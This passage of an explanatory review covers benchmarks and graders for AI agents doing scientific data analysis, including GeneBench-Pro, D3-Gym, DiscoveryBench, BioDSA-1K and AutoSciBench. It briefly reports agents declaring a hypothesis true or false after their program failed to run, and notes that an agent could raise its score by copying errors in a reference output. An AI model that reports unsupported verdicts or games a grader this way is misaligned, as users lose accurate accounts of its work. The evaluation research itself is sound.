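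Wang and colleagues then classified 900 runs by ten of the agents. About 610 runs fell short of the published result or had no valid score. The team attributes 45.1% of these to choosing the wrong method, 24.4% to insufficient time or computing power, and 3.1% to misunderstanding the task. So the agents nearly always understood the task but often chose a poor method. Many treated the scientific problem as a standard machine-learning exercise and trained a general-purpose model to predict the answer from labelled examples.

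The 45.1% should be read with caution, because some of these runs were probably competent analyses that fell short of a record without being wrong. Agents that used the same broad type of method as the paper matched its result in 37.7% of runs, against 29.6% for those that didn't, a fairly small difference. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 received the original paper and instructions to follow its method. It came within 5% of the published result on only 30 of the 90 tasks, whereas without the paper it had fully matched the result on 33. Evidently, an agent can know the right method and still fail to implement it well in the time available.

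The figure for misunderstanding is also low because the instructions specify the metric and the output format. A vague request like the doctor's would surely be misunderstood more often.

### GeneBench and GeneBench-Pro

Two benchmarks from OpenAI directly test the choices that lead to silent errors. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) introduced 103 problems in genetics and neighbouring fields in April, and *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) followed in June with a harder set of 129. Experts who reviewed the new problems estimated that a typical one would take a person 20 to 40 hours (OpenAI, *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, 2026).

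In each problem, the agent gets a short instruction, several messy data files and a computer with scientific software but no internet access. The instruction defines the quantity to estimate and lets the agent choose the method. The developers planted obstacles in the data, such as measurement errors, faulty samples, confounding and selection. The agent returns one or more numbers, which a script checks against target values. The agent gets credit only if every number is within its tolerance.

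An agent that usually makes each decision correctly can still get most analyses wrong, because one wrong choice can change the answer. Li and Ho define a decision point as a place where a plausible wrong choice leads to a materially different answer. Each problem has between 3 and 13 of them, with a median of 6. On a problem with six, an agent that makes each decision correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of attempts.

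One of the problems concerns DRX1, a fictional gene for a disease that a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy. A woman of African ancestry, say, has had a negative screening test, and the agent must estimate the risk to a child she conceives with a partner from a given list. If both parents are carriers the risk is one in four, so the formula is short:

risk = ¼ × P(she is a carrier despite the negative test) × P(the partner is a carrier)

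The difficulty is in estimating the two probabilities. The raw laboratory data contain signals that look like a missing piece of the gene but aren't, and an agent that accepts them will count too many carriers. The test also detects some faults less reliably than others, and it is poor at detecting one type of deletion in people of African ancestry. Suppose 10% of a group are carriers and the test never gives false positives. If it detects 95% of carriers, someone with a negative result has a 0.55% chance of being a carrier. If it detects only 70%, the chance is 3.2%, nearly six times higher. An agent that uses the average detection rate for everyone will badly underestimate the risk for groups in which the test detects fewer carriers.

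Estimating the partner's probability involves a selection problem, because the question is about everyone on the list, but only some of the partners have been tested, and they aren't typical of the rest. The correct answers are 0.0396 for the woman's remaining chance of being a carrier and 0.00277 for the risk to the child, which together imply that about 28% of the listed partners are carriers. Each of the shortcuts gives a believable probability.

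### Checking that only one answer is defensible

A benchmark like this is fair only if a careful analyst would reach the developers' answer. Li and Ho argue that real data rarely allow this, because each step offers several reasonable choices and the developers won't have thought of them all. With more steps, a good analysis is more likely to be marked wrong. Li and Ho therefore simulated all the data, which let them decide what caused what and how strongly.

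Li and Ho set the target to the answer a correct analysis gives on the simulated data, which can differ from the value they put into the simulation. If 100 simulated tosses of a fair coin give 53 heads, the target is 53%, not 50%. They also ran ablations, which are versions of each analysis with plausible mistakes, and checked that the answers fell clearly outside the tolerance. Conversely, they checked that reasonable differences in the cutoff for discarding bad samples didn't change the result. They also gave draft problems to strong models and read the transcripts for leaked answers and unintended ways to solve the problems.

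Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 of the problems and found faults that the internal checks had missed. In one problem, the reference program was presented as using a standard method for measuring how much two traits share the same genetic causes, but it used a different, improvised calculation. In another, the grader would have marked the reviewer's defensible way of handling uncertain ancestry as wrong. Li and Ho corrected or redesigned the faulty problems and withdrew two. The 82 reviewed problems that remain are therefore more trustworthy, but the other 47 had no outside review and may well contain similar faults.

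### Pass rates

The table shows the average share of attempts that passed, using each model's best reported setting and leaving out OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions.

| Model | GeneBench | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% |
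| Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | 16.0% |

The Pro version of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 31.5% on GeneBench-Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 37.1% for a newer model. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, higher than in June, so the fair comparison is a gain of about five points. In the same announcement, the score on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work on the command line, rose much more, from 22.4% to 64.6%. In June OpenAI thought that models might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of the year, but 37.1% is far from saturation. The newer table has no GeneBench-Pro scores for Anthropic's or Google's models.

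OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's benchmark. Between GeneBench and GeneBench-Pro, their scores fell by about half, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by nearly three quarters, though a single outside model is weak evidence. OpenAI had worried that its models would be at a disadvantage, because it had used them to find the easy problems and make them harder. One possible reason for an advantage is that the developers also used those models' transcripts to find unclear instructions, and may have ended up with wording that suits them. Artificial Analysis holds 50 of the problems for independent tests.

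### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Li and Ho compared the explanations that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave for their answers. They found that the weaker model often detected the important clue, cleaned up the data around it and then continued with its original plan, while the stronger model was more likely to change its plan.

In one problem, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to estimate how a gene affects the level of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. Both models removed the same kind of faulty calibration run. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol checked how each fragment varied with the number of copies of the gene, found that two disagreed with the rest, and averaged the other four.

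Another problem involved a drug that patients start at different times. Doctors decide when to start it partly from a blood measurement, and the drug then changes that measurement. Ignoring the measurement leaves confounding in the result, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes part of the drug's effect. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both allowed for the drug's 90-day delay, but GPT-5.5 used an ordinary model, while GPT-5.6 Sol weighted patients by how likely they had been to start treatment. In the hospital table, this weighting would count each mildly ill patient on the drug ten times, since only 10 of the 100 mildly ill patients received it, and would give the same 10-point gain.

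It is plausible that the agents failed in these cases because they noticed problems but didn't act on them, though Li and Ho drew this explanation from selected runs and didn't count how often it happens. One of their reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, had a different impression, telling OpenAI that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and weren't cautious enough about them. He may have been describing the same behaviour, since an agent that treats a warning sign as minor data cleaning is also being careless.

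### What could an agent catch by checking its own work?

Some silent errors are easy to detect for an agent that looks for them, while others depend on facts that aren't in the files.

| Silent error | A check the agent could run | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file, column or unit | Compare ranges and orders of magnitude with known values | A wrong value that looks normal |
| Dropped rows | Count the rows before and after every step | Why the values are missing |
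| Wrong estimand | Write out who and what the number covers, and compare that with the instruction | An instruction with two readings |
| Confounding or selection | Compare the groups before treatment and repeat the analysis within them | Causes that nobody measured |
| Unsuitable method | Try the method on simulated data with a known answer | A better method that the agent hasn't considered |
| Invented data | Trace every input back to a supplied file | Very little |
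| Unsupported interpretation | Change the assumptions and see whether the answer moves | Assumptions that the data can't test |

A simple calculation would have shown that the expansion rate was baseless. If every value from 50 to 90 is equally likely, the average is 70 and the standard deviation is 11.5. An agent that still gets roughly those figures after using the data has learned almost nothing from the data. The agent could also have widened the range to run from 50 to 110 and seen the average move to 80.

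Repeating the whole analysis can also help. Rawat and Flek had CMBAgent estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy five times, and the largest answer was nearly 800 times the smallest. No run produced a warning, but comparing two answers that far apart would have revealed the problem. But an agent can also make the same mistake every time. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 26% chance of passing each GeneBench-Pro problem on each attempt, it would fail all ten attempts on about 5% of the problems. It actually failed all ten on 45.7%. Some problems are harder than others, but the model seems to go wrong consistently on many of them, and taking a vote among its answers wouldn't help.

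Adding a critic to the system isn't a guarantee either. CMBAgent's longer research mode includes a critic and automatic retries, but it didn't adequately warn about a doubtful result in any of the four research tasks. Most of the errors the retries handled were software problems, such as outdated commands. The agents in *NatureBench* had better feedback, because they could request their score and its gap to the published result during the run, but they usually failed to close that gap.

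More reasoning helps. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of attempts on GeneBench-Pro with reasoning turned off, 22.5% at the medium setting and 28.7% at the maximum. The gains shrink as reasoning increases, so more reasoning alone probably wouldn't solve the rest.

Fa and Culjak argue that agents should spend this effort trying to disprove their own results. They note that a programmer's tests can show that software is wrong, whereas rerunning an analysis with different choices mostly produces more explanations that fit the same data. They want every claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, and because agents have made such attempts easier, they see less excuse for omitting them. They cite POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a series of tests to disprove a hypothesis and performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER works on existing databases, and Fa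 and Culjak accept that some claims need a new experiment.

The timing of the nurse's notes is a simpler case, because someone at the hospital knows the answer. An agent can look for a date column and, if there isn't one, ask. If nobody replies, it should report both possible results, a gain of 10 points and a loss of 30, with the assumption behind each. A grader that expects a single number in result.csv would mark that wrong.

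## How does a grader recognise a correct analysis?

A grader can pass a bad analysis or fail a good one. The table shows how each common grading method could make both mistakes on the hospital task, where the reference answer is a gain of 10 percentage points.

| What the grader checks | A wrong analysis it could pass | A right analysis it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A lucky guess of 10 | The same result written as 0.10 |
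| Match within a tolerance of 1 point | A faulty method that happens to give 10.6 | A sound method that gives 11.5 |
| Performance above a threshold | A prediction of recovery that uses notes written after discharge | A careful prediction just below the threshold |
| Match of a whole table | A table with the same mistake as the reference | The same rows in another order |
| A figure, judged by a model | A tidy chart of the wrong numbers | The right numbers in an unusual layout |
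| A rubric | An analysis that does everything except adjust for severity | An adjustment method that the rubric doesn't list |
| The conclusion alone | "The drug helps", from a program that crashed | "These data can't settle the question" |

Loosening a grader usually means fewer errors in the last column and more in the middle one.

### Numbers and thresholds

Exact matching works for answers that can take only one form, such as a count of rows. For calculated numbers, developers usually allow a tolerance, but it is hard to decide how wide to make it. CORE-Bench uses three runs of each paper's code to calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 19 times out of 20, and accepts any answer within it. With three runs, the usual formula gives the average plus or minus 4.97 standard deviations. If the runs gave 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the grader would accept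 a very lenient range, from 0.77 to 0.87. If all three gave exactly 0.82, the standard deviation would be zero, and the grader would fail an answer that differed only in the last decimal place.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) describes a real case of this. Zero-width intervals or ambiguous instructions affected eight tasks. The benchmark's developers graded those eight by hand and removed another task whose data was no longer online, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows both results. The faults were much harder to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures then were real errors by the agents.

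A better basis for a tolerance is Li and Ho's check in GeneBench that plausible mistakes give answers outside it.

A performance threshold, such as the ROC-AUC of 0.77 for ClinTox, lets the agent use any method that predicts well enough. But a threshold can be low enough for a useless model to pass. Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Gym*, describe a task in which the agent predicts how readily different polymers crystallise. The grader, which a person wrote, accepts a mean squared error of up to 350. According to the paper, a model that predicts something close to the average for every polymer could have an error of about 300, so it would pass without having learned to tell one polymer from another. A second measure would catch it:

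R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values)

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the true values and 1 for a perfect one.

### Whole tables

When the output is a table, a grader can reject many correct answers over small differences in format. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents load raw data into a central database and reshape them into 203 tables. The work is data engineering rather than scientific analysis, but the grading problem is the same. A table passes only if every column matches the reference. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 46 tables that passed. Of the 660 unmatched columns examined, 156 were correct, but the grader had rejected them over differences such as number format, rounding, row order or the treatment of missing values. In a column of economic growth rates by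 country, for example, the agent wrote fractions where the reference had percentages (0.0441 instead of 4.41 for Aruba), so all 178 values failed.

The grader had accepted 1,572 columns and wrongly rejected about 9% of the correct ones. The tables have about 12 columns each, so if the wrong rejections had been spread at random, only about a third of the fully correct tables would have passed (0.91¹² ≈ 0.32). More than that passed because the wrong rejections were concentrated in certain tables. Repairing the script raised the number of passes from 46 to 61.

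The repaired script treats percentages and decimals as equivalent. That is fair to the agent in the Aruba case, but the script may then miss a real error by a factor of 100, which is a common kind of silent error. Three engineers judged 20 of the newly accepted columns without knowing how either script had graded them, and they agreed with the repaired script on all 20, so it probably accepted few wrong columns here. Stating the unit in the instruction would have avoided the problem.

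### Figures and rubrics

Two figures can show the same result in different colours or with different axes, so most benchmarks ask a model to compare the agent's figure with the reference instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. Joseph, Husain and colleagues took 864 tasks for *AstroVisBench* (2025) from 110 astronomy notebooks, documents that combine code, text and figures. The judge model receives both figures and the code behind them, and decides whether the agent's figure has no error, a minor error or a major one.

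Five professional astronomers marked figures from the same 30 tasks, so that the team could compare the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with them. The astronomers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The marks of any two astronomers had an average correlation of 0.69, while the judge's marks had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of all five. The judge's figure is higher partly because averaging removes some of the astronomers' individual quirks. A sixth astronomer would be expected to reach about 0.80, by a standard formula for averaged ratings. The judge therefore did about as well as another expert, although Joseph and colleagues had picked it as the best of five candidates on these same tasks, which slightly inflates its result.

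Correlation also doesn't measure strictness. A judge that marked every figure one grade too low would correlate perfectly with the experts and still fail good work.

A figure can look convincing even when its numbers are wrong, so Joseph and colleagues test the data processing separately. They run the agent's code and compare the variables the figure depends on with those from the reference code. An agent that gets two of a figure's three variables right scores 2/3. This catches errors that don't show in the figure, but a program could lose marks for a correct calculation if it organises its data differently from the reference code.

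A wrong answer can pass a rubric because the program still earns marks for the steps it gets right. Suppose a rubric for the hospital task gives 20 marks each for loading the data, cleaning them, adjusting for severity, calculating the difference and saving it. A program that skips the adjustment could score 80 out of 100 even though it wrongly reports that the drug lowers recovery by 30 points. ScienceAgentBench's rubrics also deduct marks for valid but unexpected methods. Having a model apply the rubric, as SciWorkBench does, makes marking cheaper but solves neither problem.

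*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines grading methods. A model grades 108 scientific visualisation tasks using expert-written rubrics, alongside fixed checks of the code, the image and the specific case. The benchmark leaves out open-ended exploration and tasks with several valid solutions because these are hard to grade reproducibly. This makes the scores more reliable, but they can't show how agents handle the more open-ended work that scientists do.

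### Conclusions

Some benchmarks grade only the agent's conclusion, not its code. An early example is *DiscoveryBench*, by Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2025), first released in 2024. Its main part has 264 tasks from published research in fields such as sociology, biology and economics. The agent gets one or more datasets and a question, and returns a hypothesis in words. GPT-4 then compares it with a reference hypothesis on context (the cases the hypothesis covers), variables and the relationship between those variables.

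score = 100 × context × variables × relationship

The context scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The variables get an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's variables that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's variables that the agent names). The relationship scores 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if it is broader than the reference but includes it, and 0 otherwise.

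Suppose the reference is "Among this hospital's patients, the drug raises recovery by 10 points after adjustment for severity". An agent that answers "Among this hospital's patients, the drug affects recovery" has the right context. It names two of the three variables and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.8. Its relationship is too broad and gets 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives a total of 40 out of 100. An agent that says the drug lowers recovery gets a total of 0, because a wrong relationship scores 0.

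In one published example, this strictness worked well. The agent found a strong positive link between how fast body elongation evolves and how fast new species form (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹), but it hadn't accounted for other factors. The reference analysis had, and it showed no significant link, so the agent scored 0. The grading seems harsh in another example, which asked what format people most often use to document requirements in machine-learning projects "after bootstrapping" (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). The agent correctly answered "notebooks" but scored only 50 because it didn't report the percentage and its uncertainty.

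Majumder and colleagues argue that grading the conclusion is enough because the reference answers are too specific to guess. An agent might guess that two things are positively correlated, but not the exact coefficient. However, the scoring gives half marks for a broader answer. If a question already names the context and the variables, an agent could guess at random between "higher" and "lower" and average 25, about what the best agents of 2024 scored on the whole benchmark.

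In practice, guessing did worse than that. Without the data, GPT-4o scored 0 because it refused to guess, an older GPT-4 scored 4.7 and Llama-3 scored 11.5. With the data, Llama-3 scored between 11.6 and 18.9 depending on the harness, excluding a version that was told its score after each attempt. So the near tie that Zhang and colleagues mention in their survey doesn't hold for every harness, but guessing could still account for much of Llama-3's score.

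GPT-4 was a fairly accurate judge. Two of the paper's authors checked 200 examples and found it right 94% to 99% of the time on each of four steps. If the errors are independent, GPT-4 made no mistake at any step for about 89% of the scores.

A correct conclusion can still come from bad reasoning. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, 2026), experts audited how models interpreted the spectra of astronomical objects. On average, 26% of the correct answers came with physically inconsistent or invalid reasoning. A grader that checked only the answers would have passed them all. The rate may differ for data analysis, since these models were interpreting observations rather than writing analyses.

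### When the data can't settle the question

In *BioDSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025), the agent has to decide whether each of 1,029 hypotheses is true, false or not verifiable with the data provided. The hypotheses come from more than 300 biomedical studies and are mostly paired with the studies' own data.

Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate, the share of false hypotheses that the agent calls true, and a false negative rate, the share of true hypotheses that it calls false. Across seven types of study and five agents built on GPT-4o and o3-mini, false positive rates ranged from 5% to 16% and false negative rates from 9% to 19%. Separating the two is useful because a false positive might start a pointless clinical trial, while a false negative might end work on a useful drug.

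These rates look low partly because neither counts "not verifiable" as an error. An agent that always answered "not verifiable", without opening a file, would have false positive and false negative rates of 0%. It would also get full marks on a separate set of 100 hypotheses that can't be tested with the data.

The real agents were less cautious, recognising between 57% and 92% of the 100 untestable hypotheses. The best was an agent that planned its analysis and revised it over several steps. Wang and colleagues made these cases by pairing claims with unrelated datasets, so the necessary information was absent. It would be harder to recognise that the hospital question can't be answered from the table without the date of the nurse's notes, because the table has every column the analysis seems to need.

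Two further measures are less favourable to the agents. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent wrote a single program without revising it and the program failed to run, the agent still declared the hypothesis true or false in about 13% of cases. A judge model also found only 20% to 25% of the original papers' evidence in the agents' findings. A low figure doesn't prove that an analysis was wrong, because some agents may have reached the right verdict by a different valid route, but it does mean that the verdicts alone are weak evidence of the quality of the analysis.

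### Can a model write the grader?

Writing graders by hand is slow. For *D3-Gym*, PhD students spent 175 hours writing and checking graders for 50 tasks, or 3.5 hours per task. A model planned and wrote the graders for all 565 tasks in the collection for $153, about 27 cents per task. If the model-written graders were nearly as good, developers could build benchmarks and training material on a much larger scale.

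Moussa and colleagues built D3-Gym automatically from scientists' public code. Most of the team is at Ohio State University, like the developers of ScienceAgentBench. They started with 5,111 candidate tasks and removed those that relied on invented data, failed to run or produced meaningless output. The remaining 565 tasks come from 239 collections of code in the same four disciplines as ScienceAgentBench.

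Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes each grader. Given the instruction, a preview of the data and the reference output, it first plans which files to inspect, what to measure and what to accept. In a separate request, it then turns the plan into code. In one task, the agent has to map temperatures across Germany using readings from 73 weather stations. Among other things, the grader checks that the map has the right dimensions, that its root-mean-square difference from the reference map is less than 1.5 degrees, and that all temperatures are between −10 and 40 °C.

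To test this approach, Moussa and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produce ten solutions for each of the 50 tasks with human-written graders. They kept the 424 solutions that ran and graded each with both the human-written script and an automatic one. The two scripts gave the same verdict for 87.5% of these solutions.

That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because most of the solutions were wrong. The paper also gives a recall of 66.1%, the share of correct solutions that the automatic graders accepted, and a specificity of 91.0%, the share of wrong solutions that they rejected. Here "correct" means that the human-written grader accepted the solution. If p is the share of correct solutions, then:

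0.661p + 0.910(1 − p) = 0.875

This gives p = 0.14. The paper doesn't print the underlying counts, but the following ones reproduce all three percentages.

| | Human-written grader accepts | Human-written grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader accepts | 39 | 33 | 72 |
| Automatic grader rejects | 20 | 332 | 352 |
| Total | 59 | 365 | 424 |

A grader that rejected every solution would agree with the human-written graders on 365 of the 424 solutions, or 86.1%. The automatic graders agreed with them on six more. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.52 for this table, almost the same as the kappa among the astronomers.

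The automatic graders are still much more useful than one that rejects everything, since they find two thirds of the correct solutions. Without planning, recall fell to 3.4%, or two of the 59 correct solutions. But only 39 of the 72 solutions that the full method accepted were correct (54%).

Moussa and colleagues conclude instead that high specificity "ensures that accepted solutions are reliably correct". It doesn't when correct solutions are rare. Here the automatic graders accepted 33 of the 365 wrong solutions (9%) and 39 of the 59 correct ones (66%), so nearly half of the solutions they accepted were wrong. Moussa and colleagues also attribute the low recall to the automatic graders being mildly strict and rejecting borderline solutions that the human-written graders accept. That could explain at most 20 of the 53 disagreements, because in the other 33 the automatic graders accepted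 solutions that the human-written ones rejected.

The paper's appendix compares an automatic grader with a human-written one on two tasks and presents the automatic one as stricter on both. On the first task, predicting how well molecules dissolve, the automatic grader allows an error of 1.70 instead of 1.75 and is slightly stricter about the stated uncertainty. On the polymer task, it isn't clear which grader is stricter. The automatic one allows a root-mean-square error of 30, while the human-written one limits the mean squared error to 350, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of only 18.7. The automatic grader also requires an R² of at least 0.1, but this makes it stricter only if the variance of the true values is below about 390. If the variance is higher, it could accept predictions that the human-written grader rejects.

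The 54% is uncertain because some of the 33 disputed solutions may be correct. The polymer task shows that the human-written graders aren't perfect. Each task has at most ten solutions, so the 33 could also come from as few as four bad graders. In that case, checking the graders one by one would help a lot.

### Training on automatic graders

Moussa and colleagues used their graders to train Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The model attempted each task 16 times and trained on the attempts that the automatic grader passed. Qwen3-32B, the largest version they trained, produced 2,153 passing attempts. If only 54% of these were correct, the model would have trained on nearly 1,000 wrong analyses labelled as right.

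The true share of wrong solutions among those accepted may be much lower, because it depends on how often the model succeeds. On a sample of 75 D3-Gym tasks, the automatic graders accepted about 46% of the programs from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 that ran, compared with 17% on the 50 test tasks. If the graders were as accurate on this sample as on the test tasks, only about 7% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. But the higher acceptance rate could also mean that these graders are more lenient. Nobody wrote graders by hand for the sample, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

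The training did help. Moussa and colleagues tested the models on ScienceAgentBench, which has human-written graders and shares no source code with the training tasks. The table gives averages over three runs for models trained on their own accepted solutions. The last column is the success rate divided by the valid execution rate.

| Model | Success rate, before → after | Share of running programs that were correct, before → after |
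|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% → 6.9% | 25% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5% → 10.1% | 22% → 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.1% → 13.1% | 26% → 35% |

Qwen3-32B's score on the best of three attempts rose by 7.8 percentage points, or about eight of the 102 tasks. The last column of the table suggests that the smaller models learned more than how to avoid crashes, but this is less clear for Qwen3-32B. Its mistakes about the structure of the data fell by 45% and its mistakes about data types and shapes by 60%, while its logic errors rose slightly, as more programs ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

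It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the graders, because the paper doesn't report what happens if a model trains on its unfiltered attempts, or on every attempt that runs. The closest comparison is with AutoSDT-5K, an older collection of 5,000 tasks and solutions without graders. A small Qwen3 model did about 30% better after training on D3-Gym's solutions than on AutoSDT-5K's, with less than half as many examples. But D3-Gym's tasks were also selected more carefully, which could explain the difference.

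Moussa and colleagues also tried using a grader's raw score to guide an agent. GPT-5.4 made 40 attempts at the map of German temperatures and saw its score after each one. The error fell from 0.78 to 0.12 degrees, which they take as evidence that the score is reliable enough to optimise. But the score measures distance from the reference program's map, so an agent could also improve its score by copying any mistakes in that map. Hiding a few weather stations from the agent and comparing its map with their readings would show whether the map had become more accurate.

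## What should count as correct when several analyses are defensible?

Comparing an agent's answer with the output of a single reference program is fair if any competent analyst would get the same result. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving many human teams the same data and question.

### Twenty-nine teams and one football dataset

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows recorded how many matches one player and one referee had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two people had rated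 the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

Each team chose its own method, received comments from about five other teams and could then revise its analysis. The teams didn't know one another's results at that stage. Silberzahn and colleagues converted all the results to odds ratios, here the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin tone divided by the odds for players with the lightest. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the lightest-skinned players got a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, a ratio of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 in every 1,000 for the darkest-skinned.

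The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for referees to give dark-skinned players more red cards, and nine did not.

The range overstates how much the teams disagreed. The two highest estimates were extremely imprecise (the 95% interval for one of them ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and 22 of the 29 teams had estimates between 1.10 and 1.48. But the estimates still vary too much for an ordinary answer key. A benchmark that accepted only estimates within 0.10 of the median would fail 12 of the 29 teams, and one that checked only for a significant effect would fail nine.

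Choosing the best analysis as the reference wouldn't solve this. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did. The analyses that other teams rated highly were no closer together than the rest, and their median was almost the same (1.31 against 1.28). In a 2020 brain imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, teams that analysed the same scans also reached different conclusions.

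Some of the disagreement about red cards probably arose because the question can be read in two ways. Read literally, it is about a raw difference, which needs adjustment only for the number of matches. If it is about biased referees, analysts need to compare players who behave similarly on the pitch, so they would adjust for things like playing position. Twenty teams adjusted for position, while three adjusted only for the number of matches. The two readings have different estimands, so there is no reason to expect the same answer from both.

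Other choices were doubtful under any interpretation. Six teams adjusted for the number of goals a player had scored, although a red card ends a player's match and reduces his chances to score. Ten teams first adjusted for a player's club or league, but the data recorded these as of the time of collection, not when the referee gave the card. The organisers asked those teams to rerun their analyses without these variables and let them decide which version to keep. So it would be a mistake to accept every answer between 0.89 and 2.93 just because an expert produced it.

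The analysts agreed more about the conclusion than about the estimate. At the end, 78% of them endorsed the statement that the relationship is positive and its cause unknown. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports the study's advice for researchers who can't recruit 29 teams, which is to run every defensible analysis of a dataset and report how the results vary. This is called a multiverse analysis. An agent could do it with little effort, and a benchmark could require it, but someone would still have to decide which analyses are defensible.

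### How much should the instruction say?

Benchmark developers can avoid much of the disagreement by writing a more detailed instruction, but each added detail is a decision the agent no longer has to make. Here are three versions of the doctor's request about the 400 hospital patients.

| Instruction | What the agent has to decide | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the drug help patients recover?" | The estimand, the cleaning, the adjustment and how firmly to state the result | Good judgment about a whole analysis, if the grader can recognise it |
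| "By how many percentage points would 30-day recovery differ if all these patients had received the drug instead of none? Staff recorded severity on arrival." | How to clean the data and make a fair comparison | The ability to choose a suitable method and carry it out |
| "Remove repeated patients. In each severity group, subtract the recovery rate without the drug from the rate with it. Average the two differences, weighted by group size." | How to write the code | The ability to follow a method accurately |

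The most detailed version has one answer, a gain of 10 points, which a grader can check exactly. If an agent fails, the agent is clearly at fault. This version is also a realistic test for a laboratory that wants an agent to follow a fixed procedure. BixBench3, a benchmark of whole studies, likewise includes guidance on method. But an agent that would have pooled all the patients without such guidance, and reported that the drug does harm, passes this version easily.

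The vague version is closest to what the doctor said and the only one that tests whether the agent can turn a request into an estimand. But it doesn't specify how to measure the outcome, so an agent that sensibly measured days until discharge would fail if the reference program used 30-day recovery.

For a benchmark with numerical answers, the middle version seems the best default. It specifies the estimand and when staff recorded severity, the one fact the agent can't find in the files. The agent can then compare patients within severity groups, weight them or fit a regression, and a modest tolerance would cover the small differences between these methods. Giving the same agent all three versions would be more informative still. An agent that passes the detailed version but fails the middle one can write the code but doesn't adjust for severity unless told to.

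### Data with only one defensible answer

Designers can also leave the method open and construct the data so that plausible but wrong methods give wrong answers, as GeneBench's developers did with simulated data. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do all of this work. Its system produced 50 tasks in each of three fields (computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging), once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol.

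The model starts with a "concept", which names a scientific topic, a type of data and the reasoning the task should test. It then writes a "recipe" for constructing the data, hiding the answer in them and calculating that answer, and follows it to produce the files and the question. The same model attempts the task in three separate runs without seeing the answer. It also acts as a judge, reading the attempts alongside the answer to decide whether the question has one well-defined answer and how hard it is. A task counts as hard if all three attempts fail. If the task isn't both hard and well defined, the model revises the recipe or the concept and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

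One task was to count the original molecules in a sample from short DNA barcodes attached to them. In the first version, counting the distinct barcodes was enough. The revised data contained sequencing errors, so some barcodes were misread copies of others. A careful analyst can spot these because they closely resemble a more common barcode and appear in few readings. All three solvers counted the misread copies as extra molecules.

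The judge's hardest job is to explain why the solvers got different answers. Under its instructions, a task is ambiguous only if two equally faithful readings of the question lead to different answers. If a solver ignored a file or took a shortcut, that counts as the solver's mistake. The rule is sensible, but all three solvers will also fail a task if its answer key is wrong, so by looking for tasks that the solvers fail, the system will tend to collect bad keys along with hard problems.

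To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts have a bad answer key, that all 100 defeat the solvers, and that the judge catches 80 of them. Suppose 15% of the 900 sound drafts are hard. The system would then keep 20 bad tasks and 135 good ones, so 13% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it kept easy tasks too, 2% would be faulty.

The results suggest that the answer keys for the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol wrote are not often arbitrary. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.0% of these tasks correctly, and Claude Opus 5, from a different company, answered 88.9%. The models would have been very unlikely to match so many answers exactly otherwise.

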